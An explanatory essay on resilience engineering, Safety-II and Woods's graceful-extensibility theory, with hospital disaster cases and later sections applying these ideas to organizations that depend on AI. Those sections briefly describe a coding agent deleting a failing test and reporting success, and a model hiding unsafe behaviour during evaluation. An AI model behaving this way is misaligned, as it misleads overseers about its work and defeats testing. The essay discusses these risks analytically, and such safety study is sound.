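# Resilience Engineering and Safety-II for Organizations That Depend on AI

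## What is resilience engineering?

Resilience engineering is a school of safety science that studies how people and organizations cope with events nobody planned for. In most safety work, engineers list what could go wrong, estimate how likely each failure is and build barriers against it. Resilience engineers are more interested in the failures missing from that list. They study what a hospital, an airline or an online service relies on when its procedures no longer fit the situation, how it developed that ability and how it might lose it. In the older view of safety, called Safety-I, the aim is to prevent failures. The school's best-known doctrine, Safety-II, holds that safety also comes from people adjusting their work so that it goes well.

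Resilience engineering studies sociotechnical systems, in which people, machines, rules and organizations produce a result together. Examples include a hospital ward, or an online service together with the team that runs it. *The Resilience of Complex Sociotechnical Systems* (Vert and Sharpanskykh, 2026) describes such systems as underspecified. Nobody can write down in advance everything the work will require, so the people inside have to make local adjustments for the system to function at all.

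### An emergency department beyond its plan

On the evening of June 27, 2015, cornstarch powder exploded at a water park party in New Taipei City, Taiwan, and injured 499 people, most of them with serious burns. The Tamsui branch of Mackay Memorial Hospital was about a 20-minute drive away. Its emergency department had 32 beds and already held 43 patients. The first burn patient arrived 35 minutes after the explosion, before the staff had clear news of what had happened. By 23:15 the department held 88 patients.

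Chuang, Woods and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care*, reconstructed the night from records and interviews with 34 people at four hospitals. At Mackay Memorial, staff opened meeting rooms and shower rooms so that patients with milder burns could rinse their own wounds. An emergency physician called in doctors from other duties to help insert breathing tubes, which 20 patients needed. A young physician from outside the department guessed that burn ointment would run out and ordered an urgent delivery. About 50 minutes after the first wave, a manager from the hospital's network arrived and rearranged the gridlocked floor.

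Taipei Hospital, a smaller public hospital, had no burn specialists. Its vice president happened to see an early news report while off site and began mobilizing managers before the official call. *Coping With a Mass Casualty* (Chuang, Woods and colleagues, 2019), a separate study of that hospital, found that it deployed its people and space differently than it had in drills.

Of the 499 people injured, 15 died, a death rate that Chuang and colleagues call remarkable by international comparison. They sorted the hospitals' adaptations into 19 kinds and concluded that most came from individual initiative and bending regular protocols rather than from a practiced disaster plan. But while improvising, staff put off paperwork, and every hospital ended up with duplicate or missing patient identities and an incomplete list of casualties.

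The case supports the claim that staff at the two hardest-pressed hospitals had adaptive capacity, the ability of a person, team or machine to change how it works when conditions change. The plan could not handle all the patients, and staff made up for the shortfall. The death rate does not prove that improvisation saves lives, however. The victims were young (23 on average), no comparable hospital stuck to its plan and did worse, and David Woods, a co-author, is a founder of resilience engineering. Shuang Ho Hospital, which had more space and a slower stream of patients, followed some of its standard disaster procedures and got back to normal quickly.

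Adaptive capacity also draws on earlier preparation. *How One Las Vegas ED Saved Hundreds of Lives* (Menes and Tintinalli) gives the account of Kevin Menes, the physician in charge of an emergency department that officially took in 215 gunshot victims after the 2017 Las Vegas concert shooting. Menes departed from textbook procedure several times that night. He added his own category to the triage scheme, and he handed triage to a nurse when his colleagues inside fell behind. But he had spent years privately rehearsing for such an event. When the ventilators ran out, he asked for tubing that lets two patients of similar size share one machine, an idea he knew from a colleague's research.

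### Origins of the field

Resilience engineering has its roots in nuclear power. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, trained operators surrounded by instruments misunderstood what was happening inside their reactor, and the safety theories of the day could not explain why. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher, studied how operators think in control rooms, and his work influenced two younger researchers, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods. Woods spent the years after the accident at the manufacturer Westinghouse, working to improve power plant control rooms.

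In a 1983 paper, Hollnagel and Woods named a new discipline, cognitive systems engineering. Earlier researchers had studied the operator, then the machine, then the interface between them. The new discipline's main innovation was to study people and machines together as a joint cognitive system, one unit that notices, decides and acts. This is roughly the part of a sociotechnical system that does the thinking. Seen this way, the confusion at Three Mile Island looks like a failure of crew, alarms and displays together, and it matters much less whether the human or the machine made the error.

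Resilience engineering grew out of this work two decades later. Fourteen researchers met in Söderköping, Sweden, for a first symposium, which *Proceedings of the fourth Resilience Engineering Symposium* (Abrahamsson, 2013) dates to October 25–29, 2004. Hollnagel, Woods and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson edited the resulting book, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*, published in 2006. *Resilience Engineering* (Evans, 2006), a review for a group of the Royal Aeronautical Society, counted 21 papers, mostly by academics, and noted that Sweden's civil aviation authority and nuclear inspectorate had sponsored the meeting. Both agencies regulate industries that rely heavily on procedures, and the meeting they sponsored discussed what procedures leave out.

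A second symposium, on the French Riviera in November 2006, drew eighty people. By then the field had clear objections to conventional safety work, which Hollnagel and Rigaud (2006), in *Proceedings of the second resilience engineering symposium*, describe as dominated by hindsight, error counting and risk calculations. They wanted organizations to keep revising their understanding of the risks and to move resources before an accident forced them to, even while under pressure to produce and save money.

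Health care took up these ideas next. Hollnagel and Woods gave an introduction to the field at a workshop that the National Academies summarized. No tools yet existed for applying it to medicine. From 2012, a subfield called Resilient Health Care held annual conferences and published a series of books.

Resilience engineering also spread to software, where site reliability engineers keep large services running and respond when they break. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) describes companies that, against conventional wisdom, welcome small failures even during important periods of operation. Handling them teaches engineers to recognize an anomaly, coordinate across roles, stop a failure from cascading and decide which functions to save first. Afterwards the team reviews the event without looking for someone to blame. The next failure will probably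 look quite different, so the company values the general skill more than the particular fix. The practice rests on the assumption that surprises will keep coming however well a company plans and however much it automates.

The word "engineering" in resilience engineering covers two different jobs. Resilience engineers try to protect the adaptive capacity that an organization already has and, more ambitiously, to give it capacity it lacks. The physician and safety researcher Richard Cook explained the difference with the example of bone. A doctor who sets a fracture relies on the bone's existing ability to heal, and people set bones long before anyone knew how bone heals. A drug that strengthens bone changes the mechanism itself, and developing one takes a much deeper understanding.

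### What the word "resilience" means

As the field grew, its central word became vaguer. Woods (2015) called the concept "hyper-popular" and sorted its technical uses under four headings.

*Rebound* is the return to normal after a shock. Mackay Memorial rebounded at about two in the morning, when its emergency department resumed regular work.

*Robustness* is the ability to withstand disturbances that were foreseen and designed for. Shuang Ho Hospital had enough space and capacity that night to follow some of its procedures for such an event, including a numbering system for registering mass casualties.

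*Graceful extensibility* is the ability to stretch beyond normal limits when a surprise arrives. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse of performance when events exceed what a system can handle. The shower rooms at Mackay Memorial are a small example of graceful extensibility. Woods later built a theory on the concept.

*Sustained adaptability* is the ability to keep adapting over long periods as conditions change. An observer cannot judge it from one night at the hospital. They would have to return years later, after the experienced staff had left and the budget had shrunk, and watch the hospital respond to a different kind of disaster.

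People in the field sometimes mixed these meanings. *Taking Things in One's Stride*, a chapter of the 2006 book, defines resilience as a feature that lets a system respond to sudden, unanticipated demands and then return quickly to normal. This definition combines extensibility with rebound. Evans summed up the book's subject as robustness to hazards, which is close to the interpretation Woods most wanted to move away from.

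Woods insists on the difference because, in his account, a surprise reveals that the organization's model of its own situation was wrong. A longer list of known events or better probability estimates would not have solved this problem. Every system has limits that keep shifting, and the people in charge tend to be overconfident about where those limits are. Staff see trouble coming and quietly fill the gaps. Because they do it well, the system looks sturdier than it is, and a manager looking for savings may cut the people and spare time that kept it working.

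Hollnagel took a different approach and asked what an organization has to be able to do in order to perform resiliently. He arrived at four potentials:

- to respond to what happens,
- to monitor what could soon matter,
- to learn from experience,
- to anticipate what may come later.

Both hospital stories contain examples of the four potentials. Staff in Taiwan were responding when they turned shower rooms into treatment space, and the physician who ordered ointment before it ran out was anticipating. In Las Vegas, Menes was monitoring the room, continually scanning for bottlenecks and patients about to collapse. The shared ventilator came from learning that a colleague had done years before. Hollnagel also devised a way for an organization to assess the four potentials and find out which it neglects.

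Definitions of resilience still differ widely. Vert and Sharpanskykh found 484 definitions and conceptualizations in 88 review papers on the resilience of sociotechnical systems, with 281 different expressions for the adverse events alone. They nevertheless argue that there is a hidden consensus. About 97% of the entries treat resilience as a process or as the result of actions, 93% mention something adverse, 54% name something worth preserving, and about a third add a constraint such as speed or cost. They write that resilience essentially means moving from an undesirable state to a desirable one "in a satisfactory way".

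This formula is probably right but not much help, because rebound and graceful extensibility both fit it. The disagreement returns as soon as a hospital has to choose between buying spare beds and giving its staff time to practice for the unexpected. Vert and Sharpanskykh also conclude that people are central to resilience, but they excluded papers on purely technical systems from the start, which partly explains the conclusion.

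### Organizations that depend on AI

An organization depends on AI when AI does work, makes decisions or responds to faults, and people can no longer readily take over all of these tasks. A clinic whose receptionists use a language model to draft appointment letters does not depend on it, because the receptionists could write the letters themselves tomorrow. An online service does depend on AI if AI agents write most of its code and repair most of its outages, and the company now employs four engineers where it once had forty. Even if those four are excellent, they cannot take over forty people's work during an outage, and they may never have looked at the part of the system that is failing.

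The word "readily" makes dependence a matter of degree, and the degree can vary within one organization. A rough test is whether, if the AI stopped this afternoon, the staff could do its work to an acceptable standard before serious harm followed. A bank might pass this test for mortgage applications, which can wait a week, but fail it for fraud detection, which is more urgent.

Organizations relied on machines they could not replace by hand long before AI. A modern hospital cannot run without electricity, for example, but its staff still decide which patient to treat first. Dependence on AI can extend to noticing, deciding and acting, the activities that define a joint cognitive system. The staff in New Taipei City and Las Vegas needed to do all three once their plans no longer fitted the situation.

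Woods defines graceful extensibility as an ability of "a system" and does not specify which parts of the system, human or machine, provide it. The studies behind the definition, however, are studies of people: emergency room staff, intensive care clinicians, and soldiers. The founders' definitions thus leave open the central question of whether AI removes the human ability to adapt, which resilience engineers regard as the source of resilience, or can supply that ability itself. One answer is that AI takes away the everyday practice and spare capacity that people need to improvise, leaving the organization brittle when something unexpected happens that the AI cannot handle. The opposite answer is that any part of a joint cognitive system can provide adaptive capacity, and that AI agents able to spot trouble and devise new responses can do so as well as people, or better.

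## How does Safety-II differ from preventing failures?

An organization has to divide its limited time and money for safety between preventing failures and helping people adapt. Safety-II is Hollnagel's case for spending more on adaptation. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), a white paper from EUROCONTROL, the agency that coordinates European air traffic, opens by explaining why aviation took an interest. Airlines had just had their safest year on record, so they had few accidents left to learn from. But traffic kept growing, so the accident rate had to keep falling just to hold the number of accidents steady.

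### The argument from 9,999 successes

*From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper by Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), applies the argument to health care. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, it succeeds 9,999 times. Regulators require a report on the failure, investigators look for its cause and managers try to remove that cause, but hardly anyone examines the successes. Failure rates in hospitals are higher, at a few percent and by some counts up to 10 percent, but success is still the normal outcome.

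Hollnagel and colleagues argue that staff succeed by adjusting their work to the situation, not by doing exactly what the procedures prescribe. Some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies in force, and a guideline for a common complaint such as headache or asthma can run to fifty pages. An emergency physician who read and applied all of it for every patient would have almost no time left to treat anyone. So staff save time, make do with missing information and allow for what their colleagues are likely to do. These adjustments are approximate, and usually they are good enough. Occasionally several of them combine in a way nobody expected, and a patient comes to harm. On this account, success and failure both come from the same kind of adjustments. Safety-I, as Hollnagel describes it, assumes instead that a system either works as designed or has broken down, and that the two states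 have different causes.

If success and failure share an origin, accident files are a biased sample. Suppose investigators review ten medication errors and find that the nurse had skipped a second check in nine of them. Whether skipping appears to be the cause depends on how often nurses also skip the check on uneventful rounds. If they skip it on nine out of ten, skipping makes no difference to the risk. If they skip it on only one in ten, the odds of an error are 81 times as high when they skip. The accident files are identical in both cases, so investigators can only tell them apart by studying ordinary rounds.

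Hollnagel and colleagues conclude that managers cannot make work safe by constraining it, because the flexibility they would remove also produces good outcomes. They advise hospitals to choose which events to study by frequency rather than severity, since frequent events are easier to understand and small improvements to them add up.

The sampling argument is the strongest part of this. Medical researchers compare patients with healthy controls for the same reason. The argument supports studying successes alongside failures, but it does not show that people learn more from successes. The conclusion about constraints is too sweeping. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) gives the locked cockpit door as a counterexample. The lock once allowed a suicidal Germanwings copilot to shut out his captain, but she judges that a door without a lock would be more dangerous because hijackers are the more likely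 threat.

### How safety engineers prevent failures

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who co-edited the founding book of resilience engineering, has become one of Safety-II's sharpest critics. She describes mainstream safety engineering as the control of hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, which is an outcome its stakeholders find unacceptable. In a *hazard analysis*, engineers work out how the system could get into such a state, including under the worst conditions, and then try to eliminate the hazard through design. For example, hospital staff sometimes connect a feeding tube to a line meant for medication or oxygen, and connectors that do not fit each other make this mistake impossible. If eliminating a hazard costs too much, engineers try to make it rarer or, failing that, to limit the harm.

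In *probabilistic risk assessment*, analysts estimate how likely each component is to fail and combine the estimates along the sequences of events that end in an accident. Regulators can then set a target. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives the target for catastrophic failures in commercial aviation as a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The accuracy of the result depends on the assumptions behind it. For example, two seals that each fail once in 1,000 uses will fail together once in a million uses, provided that nothing makes them fail at the same time. The space shuttle Challenger had a backup for the rubber seal that failed in 1986, but *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) recounts that both seals depended on the weather and both failed. Analysts can include such common causes in their models once they have identified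 them.

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Its developers state each claim and the evidence for it. They can also assign people to challenge the argument, settle disputes and revise it later. A reviewer can then identify the assumption that the conclusion mainly depends on, which is hard to do from test results alone.

Leveson's own method starts from systems theory and treats accidents as failures of control, which includes training, feedback, management and regulation as well as valves and software. In one of her cases, a nurse did not give a patient a required drug before surgery. The nurse had never given it before similar operations, and no harm had followed. This was a new type of operation that required the drug, but nobody had told the nurse. The handoff between doctor and nurse did not cover it, the electronic record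 did not specify who was responsible, and everyone thought somebody else was doing it. An investigator looking for a root cause would stop at the nurse. Leveson looks for the missing instructions and feedback, and would change the handoff, the record and the way the hospital introduces new procedures. The hospital investigated in this way only after the third such omission.

All of these methods look ahead, and engineers can use them without thinking of people as defective parts. However, someone has to name the loss in advance.

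### Normal accidents and high-reliability organizations

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that foresight could ever be enough to prevent failures. In his theory of normal accidents, some systems have such complex interactions that small failures combine in ways operators cannot understand at the time. The operators then need the freedom to work out what is happening. Tightly coupled systems, in which one step follows another quickly with no slack, need strict central control. A system with both properties needs these two opposite kinds of management at once, so Perrow concluded that nobody can run it safely forever.

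Other researchers studied organizations that had run dangerous technology with very few accidents, and called them high-reliability organizations. Their staff worried constantly about failure, kept backups, and shifted authority to the people closest to a problem when a crisis began. Leaders made this possible by training everyone centrally in how to make decisions. Haavik reports the complaint that resilience engineering adds little to these findings, and the two schools do overlap. Woods himself co-wrote a sympathetic chapter on high-reliability theory (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*).

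Leveson also rejects high-reliability theory. She argues that reliability is not the same as safety, because a gun fires as reliably in a crowded mall as in an empty desert but is less safe in the mall. She also says that organizations that strictly followed the theory's principles had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, citing the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Two disasters do not refute the theory, but they are a reason not to infer safety from a good record and a stated commitment to the right principles.

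### Is Safety-I a caricature?

In *Safety III*, an earlier paper, Leveson (2020) writes that she does not recognize Safety-I from her 40 years in the profession. Hollnagel says engineers believe that designers can foresee everything that may go wrong, but she has never met an engineer who believed this, and engineers have a stock phrase, "unknown unknowns", for what they expect to miss. They also don't simply wait for accidents, just as hospitals sterilize instruments before anyone catches an infection. Engineers keep people in automated systems because people can handle the unexpected. She also accuses Hollnagel of conflating workplace safety, which has often concentrated on workers' behavior, with the safety of engineered products, which has a different history and different methods. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward" because it reminds her of industries that left safety to their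 operators and then blamed them for the accidents.

Hollnagel and colleagues had anticipated part of this in 2015. They called the two views complementary, wanted to keep many existing methods and said that clinicians already mix the two. Their main targets were policymakers, managers and regulators, who are far from the work and find it easier to count the few failures than the many successes. They also complained that hospitals had borrowed simple cause-and-effect models from industry just as industry was outgrowing them. Leveson finds concessions like keeping existing methods frustrating. She says Hollnagel's first book on Safety-II spends 200 pages tearing down successful practices and then recommends continuing them.

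Leveson is right about engineering. Hollnagel's description of Safety-I fits a hospital department that collects incident reports much better than it fits a team designing an aircraft, and Leveson says that prevention is less systematic in health care than elsewhere. It is still unclear whether health care needs a new doctrine or a better version of the old one. Lawton (2018) prefers a better version, arguing in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)* that nobody should dismiss Safety-I merely because programs run in its name often neglect its systems thinking.

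Leveson also objects that "going right" is too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota, which is something going right, while it poisons the surrounding land. The reply is that only *acceptable* outcomes count as successes in Safety-II, and poisoned land is not acceptable. But then somebody has to specify which outcomes are unacceptable, which amounts to listing losses. Haavik reports that, according to critics, this turns Safety-II back into Safety-I. As a definition of safety, it probably does, but Safety-II's advice about what to study still stands.

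### The missing evidence

In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) criticized Safety-II together with related movements that he calls the "New View". He found no peer-reviewed evidence that any of them reduces accidents or injuries. He wrote that they have only one method of their own, a technique for analyzing work, and otherwise rely on traditional methods, so if injuries fell, nobody could tell which ideas caused the drop. He also noted that Australian construction firms have measured positive safety activities since 1994, but researchers rarely found a reliable link between those measures and injuries.

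Cooper thinks focusing on success makes people complacent. If 99.9% of American workers had survived 2019, 125,000 would have died. There were actually 5,333 fatal injuries, and he credits the lower number to attention to what goes wrong. His most vivid example is deep-sea fishing, where skippers decide alone and keep fishing as conditions get worse. He reports that formal safety structures halve the rate of fatal incidents.

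Neither argument is a sound objection to Safety-II. Hollnagel wants to know what produces the 99.9%, and he never proposed being satisfied with it. A fleet without formal safety structures is a poor test of Safety-II, which would keep most existing safety practices.

The charge about evidence is harder to answer. Hollnagel has described Safety-II as a new perspective rather than a new practice, and a perspective can't be tested in a trial. But the 2015 white paper also claims that managers can show their safety efforts have worked by counting what goes well. That claim needs a test, and Cooper was entitled to ask for one. Studies of Safety-II programs exist, but they bear more on whether anyone can build resilience deliberately than on how Safety-II differs from prevention.

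### Telling good adjustments from dangerous ones

Leveson's nurse made the same choice many times without harm before a change in the operation made it dangerous. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw and a gradual change in how operators worked led to a massive overdose. In both cases, someone studying successful work would have recorded a harmless habit. Leveson draws on Rasmussen's argument that people under pressure to be efficient drift toward the limits of what is safe and usually discover those limits by crossing them. Even then, there may be no accident, which leads them to believe that crossing the limits is safe.

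This is a serious problem for Safety-II, because a manager who wants to support good adjustments has to recognize them beforehand. Hollnagel and colleagues ask managers to stay alert to the possibility of failure and to look for conditions in which variation becomes hard to control. Small adjustments can then dampen a harmful combination before it grows. This advice is sensible where work is frequent and mistakes are small, because staff get many chances to notice that something is off. It would not have helped the nurse, who had no way of knowing that conditions had changed.

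Leveson would design the system so that people can vary their work without causing a loss. For that, they need to find out in time that something is wrong and have some way to undo it. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, skilled operators tried to improvise, but the tsunami had flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and they could not make up for the loss of their instruments and controls. The two camps are closer here than their language suggests, since Leveson wants engineers to build in room for adjustment and Hollnagel wants managers to find out how staff use it. But neither can tell good adjustments from bad ones with certainty, so it matters a great deal whether a bad one can be undone.

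### When the thing that varies is an AI

Hollnagel and colleagues wrote that technology works on its own only where its surroundings are predictable, and that people handle the surprises elsewhere. This division of labor does not hold for AI agents, which also adjust to surprises. When a failing test keeps a coding agent from finishing a task, the agent may find that a software library is missing and install a suitable substitute, or it may delete the test and report success. Both responses come from the same general skill at getting past obstacles. A company that reads only its incident reports will learn about the deleted tests but not the useful repairs. If it responds by forbidding every departure from instructions, it will lose those repairs as well.

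The sampling argument therefore applies quite well to AI. Before a company blames an outage on a habit of its agents, it should find out how often they do the same thing when nothing breaks. This is easier than observing nurses on a ward because ordinary agent work leaves logs, although interpreting them well requires its own methods.

### Harms that must not happen once

The advice to study frequent events before severe ones is wrong for some AI risks. Navaie describes AI safety research as the attempt to show that certain harms, such as the loss of human control over advanced AI, will never occur. Researchers cannot cause a catastrophe in order to study it, and nobody can recover from an irreversible one and do better next time. If a model gives an attacker a working recipe for a pathogen, its harmless answers to thousands of other biology questions do not make up for it.

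Even a long record of success can leave room for many failures. If a model passes 10,000 independent trials without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that handles ten million such tasks a month would have about 3,000 failures. The rate could be higher still if the trials don't resemble real use.

Testers can find more failures by looking for them than by waiting for them. An expert who spends a week trying to make a model misbehave will learn things that a year of ordinary customer use would not reveal. Still, as Navaie points out, no finite set of tests can cover the practically unlimited inputs a general-purpose model may receive, and a model may hide unsafe behavior during evaluation. In a safety case, the developer must explain why the evidence should nevertheless apply to real use, which gives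 outsiders a specific argument to challenge. At present, outsiders seem to do this too rarely. In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its central claim. The sample was small and only one person coded it, but it suggests that a safety case for an AI system may rest on evidence nobody else has checked.

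Limits on capability are the most dependable of the three for preventing the worst harms. An agent without access to the payment system cannot empty the company's account, whatever its reasoning and however cleverly someone has manipulated it. This is Leveson's first choice, to design the hazard out. It also protects against surprises better than critics of prevention tend to admit, because the company has to foresee only the loss, not how it might happen. The drawback, which Hollnagel warned about, is that the same agent cannot make an urgent payment in an emergency.

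### What the tests leave out

Prevention fails when nobody has identified the loss to be prevented, or when the argument for safety depends on unstated conditions that no longer hold. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) collected examples from older disasters and applied them to AI. (AUC is a common score for how well a model separates one class of cases from another.) They argue that AI developers keep mistaking good components for a safe system. Their definition of an AI system includes the people who choose its goals, the incentives they work under and the organization that deploys it.

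One of their cases is a model that American health care providers used to decide which patients should get extra care. It estimated how sick patients were from how much their care had cost. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had been worried about bias and still missed this. Testing how accurately the model predicted costs would not have exposed the problem, because the mistake was choosing to predict costs in the first place.

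Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a safety argument can fail when it is reused in a new setting. Boeing defended a new subsystem to regulators by citing its successful use in a military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in key ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal crashes followed. A safety argument could easily fail in the same way when an AI model that has performed well in one company's software is used in another's with different permissions. A safety case should state the conditions under which it holds, and somebody has to notice when they change. The people doing the work are often the first to notice, which is a good reason to study ordinary work even in an organization that otherwise follows Leveson.

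Kroll and colleagues also object to using people as a vague last line of defense. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognize a woman with a bicycle and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. Uber had relied on the driver to intervene when the system failed, even though she was not actively controlling it. A company can make the same mistake in the name of Safety-II if it praises its staff's ability to adapt but doesn't give them the information or time to do so.

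Kroll and colleagues reject talk of existential risk from AI because they think it distracts from harms in real systems, whereas Navaie builds his standards of evidence around such risks. The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem, because a hospital can both check how its triage model treats patients and deny the model access to anything it could use to cause a catastrophe.

The other conflict is over whether disasters come as a surprise. Resilience engineers prepare for events that nobody foresaw, but Kroll and colleagues say that in the disasters they discuss, people had usually known about the hazards and failed to act. Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it. The bank changed the assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later it collapsed. The bank needed someone with the authority to act on the warning,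 so better improvisation would not have been the obvious remedy.

However, their evidence has the weakness that Hollnagel identified, because they drew their lessons from disasters. Rushed schedules, reluctance to hear bad news and ignored warnings are probably also common in organizations that never have a disaster, and a list of catastrophes cannot show how much each of these raises the risk. To find out, someone would have to study AI companies that rushed a release without a disaster and ask whether they were careful in some other way or just lucky.

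## How do systems stretch when demand exceeds their limits?

An organization may get through a surprise by luck or because it had something in reserve. In 2018 Woods published the theory of graceful extensibility, which describes what that reserve consists of and how organizations use it up. The theory has ten "proto-theorems", which he means to hold for everything that adapts, from living cells to societies. Woods (2019) describes it as the first comprehensive and formal account of how human systems succeed and fail as they grow more complex, which is a large claim given that the proto-theorems are written in ordinary prose.

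### Finite resources and constant change

Woods assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Both assumptions sound banal, but people often ignore them when they design systems, according to *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020), a Surfing Complexity blog post about the theory. A company ignores the first if its emergency procedure needs six engineers and only two work at night, and a hospital ignores the second if it sizes its emergency department for last year's patient numbers.

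The theory describes *units of adaptive behavior*, a unit being anything that can adjust what it does as conditions change. A nurse, her ward and the hospital that runs it are all units. Each unit can meet a range of demands by adjusting in its usual ways. Its *capacity for maneuver* is the room it has left to respond to present and future demands. A unit that has used up this room has reached *saturation* and cannot keep pace with new demands.

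Capacity for maneuver depends on more than the number of free beds. An emergency department with 30 places and 24 patients has room for six more, but not if all six need the same surgeon. The risk of saturation also depends on expected demand, since six free places are plenty on a quiet Sunday but very few after a bus crash.

### The ten proto-theorems

Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021), in *Graceful extensibility in asset management*, divided the theory into 24 detailed statements so that they could test it on a failed train. The ten main statements fall into three groups. In simpler words than Woods's, the group on managing the risk of saturation runs:

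1. Every unit has a finite capacity to adapt.
2. Events will keep occurring that exceed this capacity.
3. Every unit therefore needs some way to extend its capacity when demand threatens to exhaust it.

In a plenary lecture for the IEEE Control Systems Society, Woods shortened this to "viability requires extensibility". An observer cannot judge extensibility from ordinary performance. Suppose two call centers both answer within a minute on a normal day. When calls rise 20% above what the centers can normally handle, one takes two minutes to answer, while the other, which is brittle, drops half its callers. Woods adds that staying in control takes more effort as the room to maneuver shrinks, so a unit often has the least capacity left to find more room when it most needs it.

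The ability to stretch therefore has to exist before the surprise. *Colliding Dilemmas*, by Stephens, Woods and colleagues, describes how hospital staff prepare. Emergency departments put some patients in beds and others in chairs, so that staff can quickly shift their attention to the sicker patients when many patients arrive at once. Intensive care units decide in advance which patients they could move to a less intensive ward.

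The second group covers networks of units:

4. No unit can manage the risk of saturation alone, so units have to coordinate.
5. Neighboring units can extend or shrink one another's capacity.
6. When units pursue their own goals, they change the pressures on their neighbors, which then have to strike a different balance among their own goals.

The fourth statement is close to Ashby's law, an older principle about how varied a controller's responses must be. The other two are easiest to see in a hospital. Stephens and colleagues describe an intensive care unit that delayed or refused patients from the emergency department until staff there had finished laboratory tests or intensive treatment. A policy of one nurse per patient may have prompted this. The unit protected its own spare capacity by using up the emergency department's, although research has found that critically ill patients do worse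 when their transfer is delayed. One emergency department facing such delays moved admitted patients into the hallways of other wards without asking.

One unit can also pass pressure to another without intending to. After budget cuts, inpatient psychiatric units delayed accepting new patients. The emergency department responded by setting up its own area where one nurse could watch up to six psychiatric patients. At weekends, when insurance rules made admission difficult, it also relaxed its standards for sending mental health patients home. The delays pushed the emergency department towards taking more risks with discharges, although nobody in the psychiatric units had decided that it should.

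Units can also cooperate. Another emergency department gave up one of its five treatment areas to patients waiting for a bed elsewhere, and the inpatient services supplied the nurses. This arrangement gave both sides more room. But cooperation takes time and requires each unit to understand the other's situation. Stephens and colleagues suspect that managers discourage it by judging each unit on its own figures.

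The third group, which Woods calls "outmaneuvering constraints", is mostly about what units cannot see:

7. A unit performs differently near saturation than far from it. It needs both a base capacity for ordinary demands and an extended capacity for surprises, and each limits the other.
8. Every unit occupies a particular place in the network, and no place is best for seeing or running the whole.
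9. Every point of view reveals some things and hides others, so units have to compare several.
10. Every unit's picture of its own and others' capacity is partly wrong and needs continual correction.

Base and extended capacity compete for the same resources. A hospital that spends its money on faster check-in cannot spend it on spare ventilators. Woods expects the errors in the tenth statement to lean toward overconfidence, with units overestimating what they can handle, underestimating how demand will change and discovering their limits only by running into them. Skilled staff add to the error by making hard work look easy, which Woods calls the law of fluency.

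### Three ways adaptation breaks down

Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, identify three patterns that recur when units fail to adapt.

In *decompensation*, problems grow and spread faster than a unit can decide on responses and carry them out. Woods's example is urban firefighting. A commander who asks for more crews only when the need is certain has asked too late. If the crews take ten minutes to arrive and the fire doubles in size every five, they will find a fire four times as large as the one they were called to. Good commanders therefore anticipate the need, keep a reserve, and try never to commit every crew at once.

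Units *work at cross-purposes* when each does what makes sense locally but the whole system suffers. For example, an overcrowded emergency department can refuse ambulances to relieve its own staff, but this sends the patients to nearby departments. If those are also nearly full, they may start refusing ambulances too. Some regions forbid the practice for this reason. The remedy is to coordinate the units, and a ban is a crude way to do that.

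A unit *gets stuck in outdated behavior* when it keeps relying on what worked before conditions changed. In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing at launch, and foam had come loose on earlier flights without disaster. Woods argues that NASA, under pressure to keep flying, discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits. An organization avoids this by revising its beliefs in response to warnings, before an accident happens, which is hard when the old beliefs have served it well.

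### When everyone needs help at once

Much of the theory depends on neighboring units having spare capacity to share. Suppose three units can each handle 100 tasks a day and usually receive 70. If one receives 130, it is short by 30, and the other two can cover the gap with their combined spare capacity of 60. If all three receive 130 on the same day, demand is 390 against a capacity of 300, and no unit can help another.

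| Units that surge | Total demand | Spare capacity in the other units | Tasks left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 90 | 0 |
| One | 270 | 60 | 0 |
| Two | 330 | 30 | 30 |
| Three | 390 | 0 | 90 |

How much lending helps depends on whether the surges coincide. Suppose each of three units surges on 10% of days and falls 30 tasks short when it does. Without lending, an average of nine tasks a day go undone. If the units lend and their surges are independent, two units surge together on 2.7% of days and all three on 0.1%, so the average falls to 0.9 tasks, a 90% reduction. If the surges always coincide, lending doesn't help and the average stays at nine, even though each unit surges just as often.

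Even a modest overlap between surges greatly increases the number of undone tasks. Suppose one in five of each unit's surges has a cause that hits all three units together, and the rest are independent. An average of about 2.4 tasks a day then go undone, more than two and a half times as many as with fully independent surges. Three quarters of the undone tasks fall on the 2% of days when the shared cause occurs.

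These figures assume that neighbors lend everything they can spare. If each of the two neighbors holds back 20 of the 30 it could spare in case its own demand rises, a unit that surges alone gets only 20 of the 30 it needs. Stephens and colleagues found that hospital wards did much the same by reserving beds they did not yet need. This is prudent for each ward, but it makes the shared reserve smaller than the wards' total spare capacity.

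### Why AI systems may surge together

Copies of one AI model are well suited to backing each other up when the only problem is volume. If one customer's workload triples while the others' stay flat, a provider with spare hardware can start more copies within minutes, whereas a hospital cannot add nurses that quickly.

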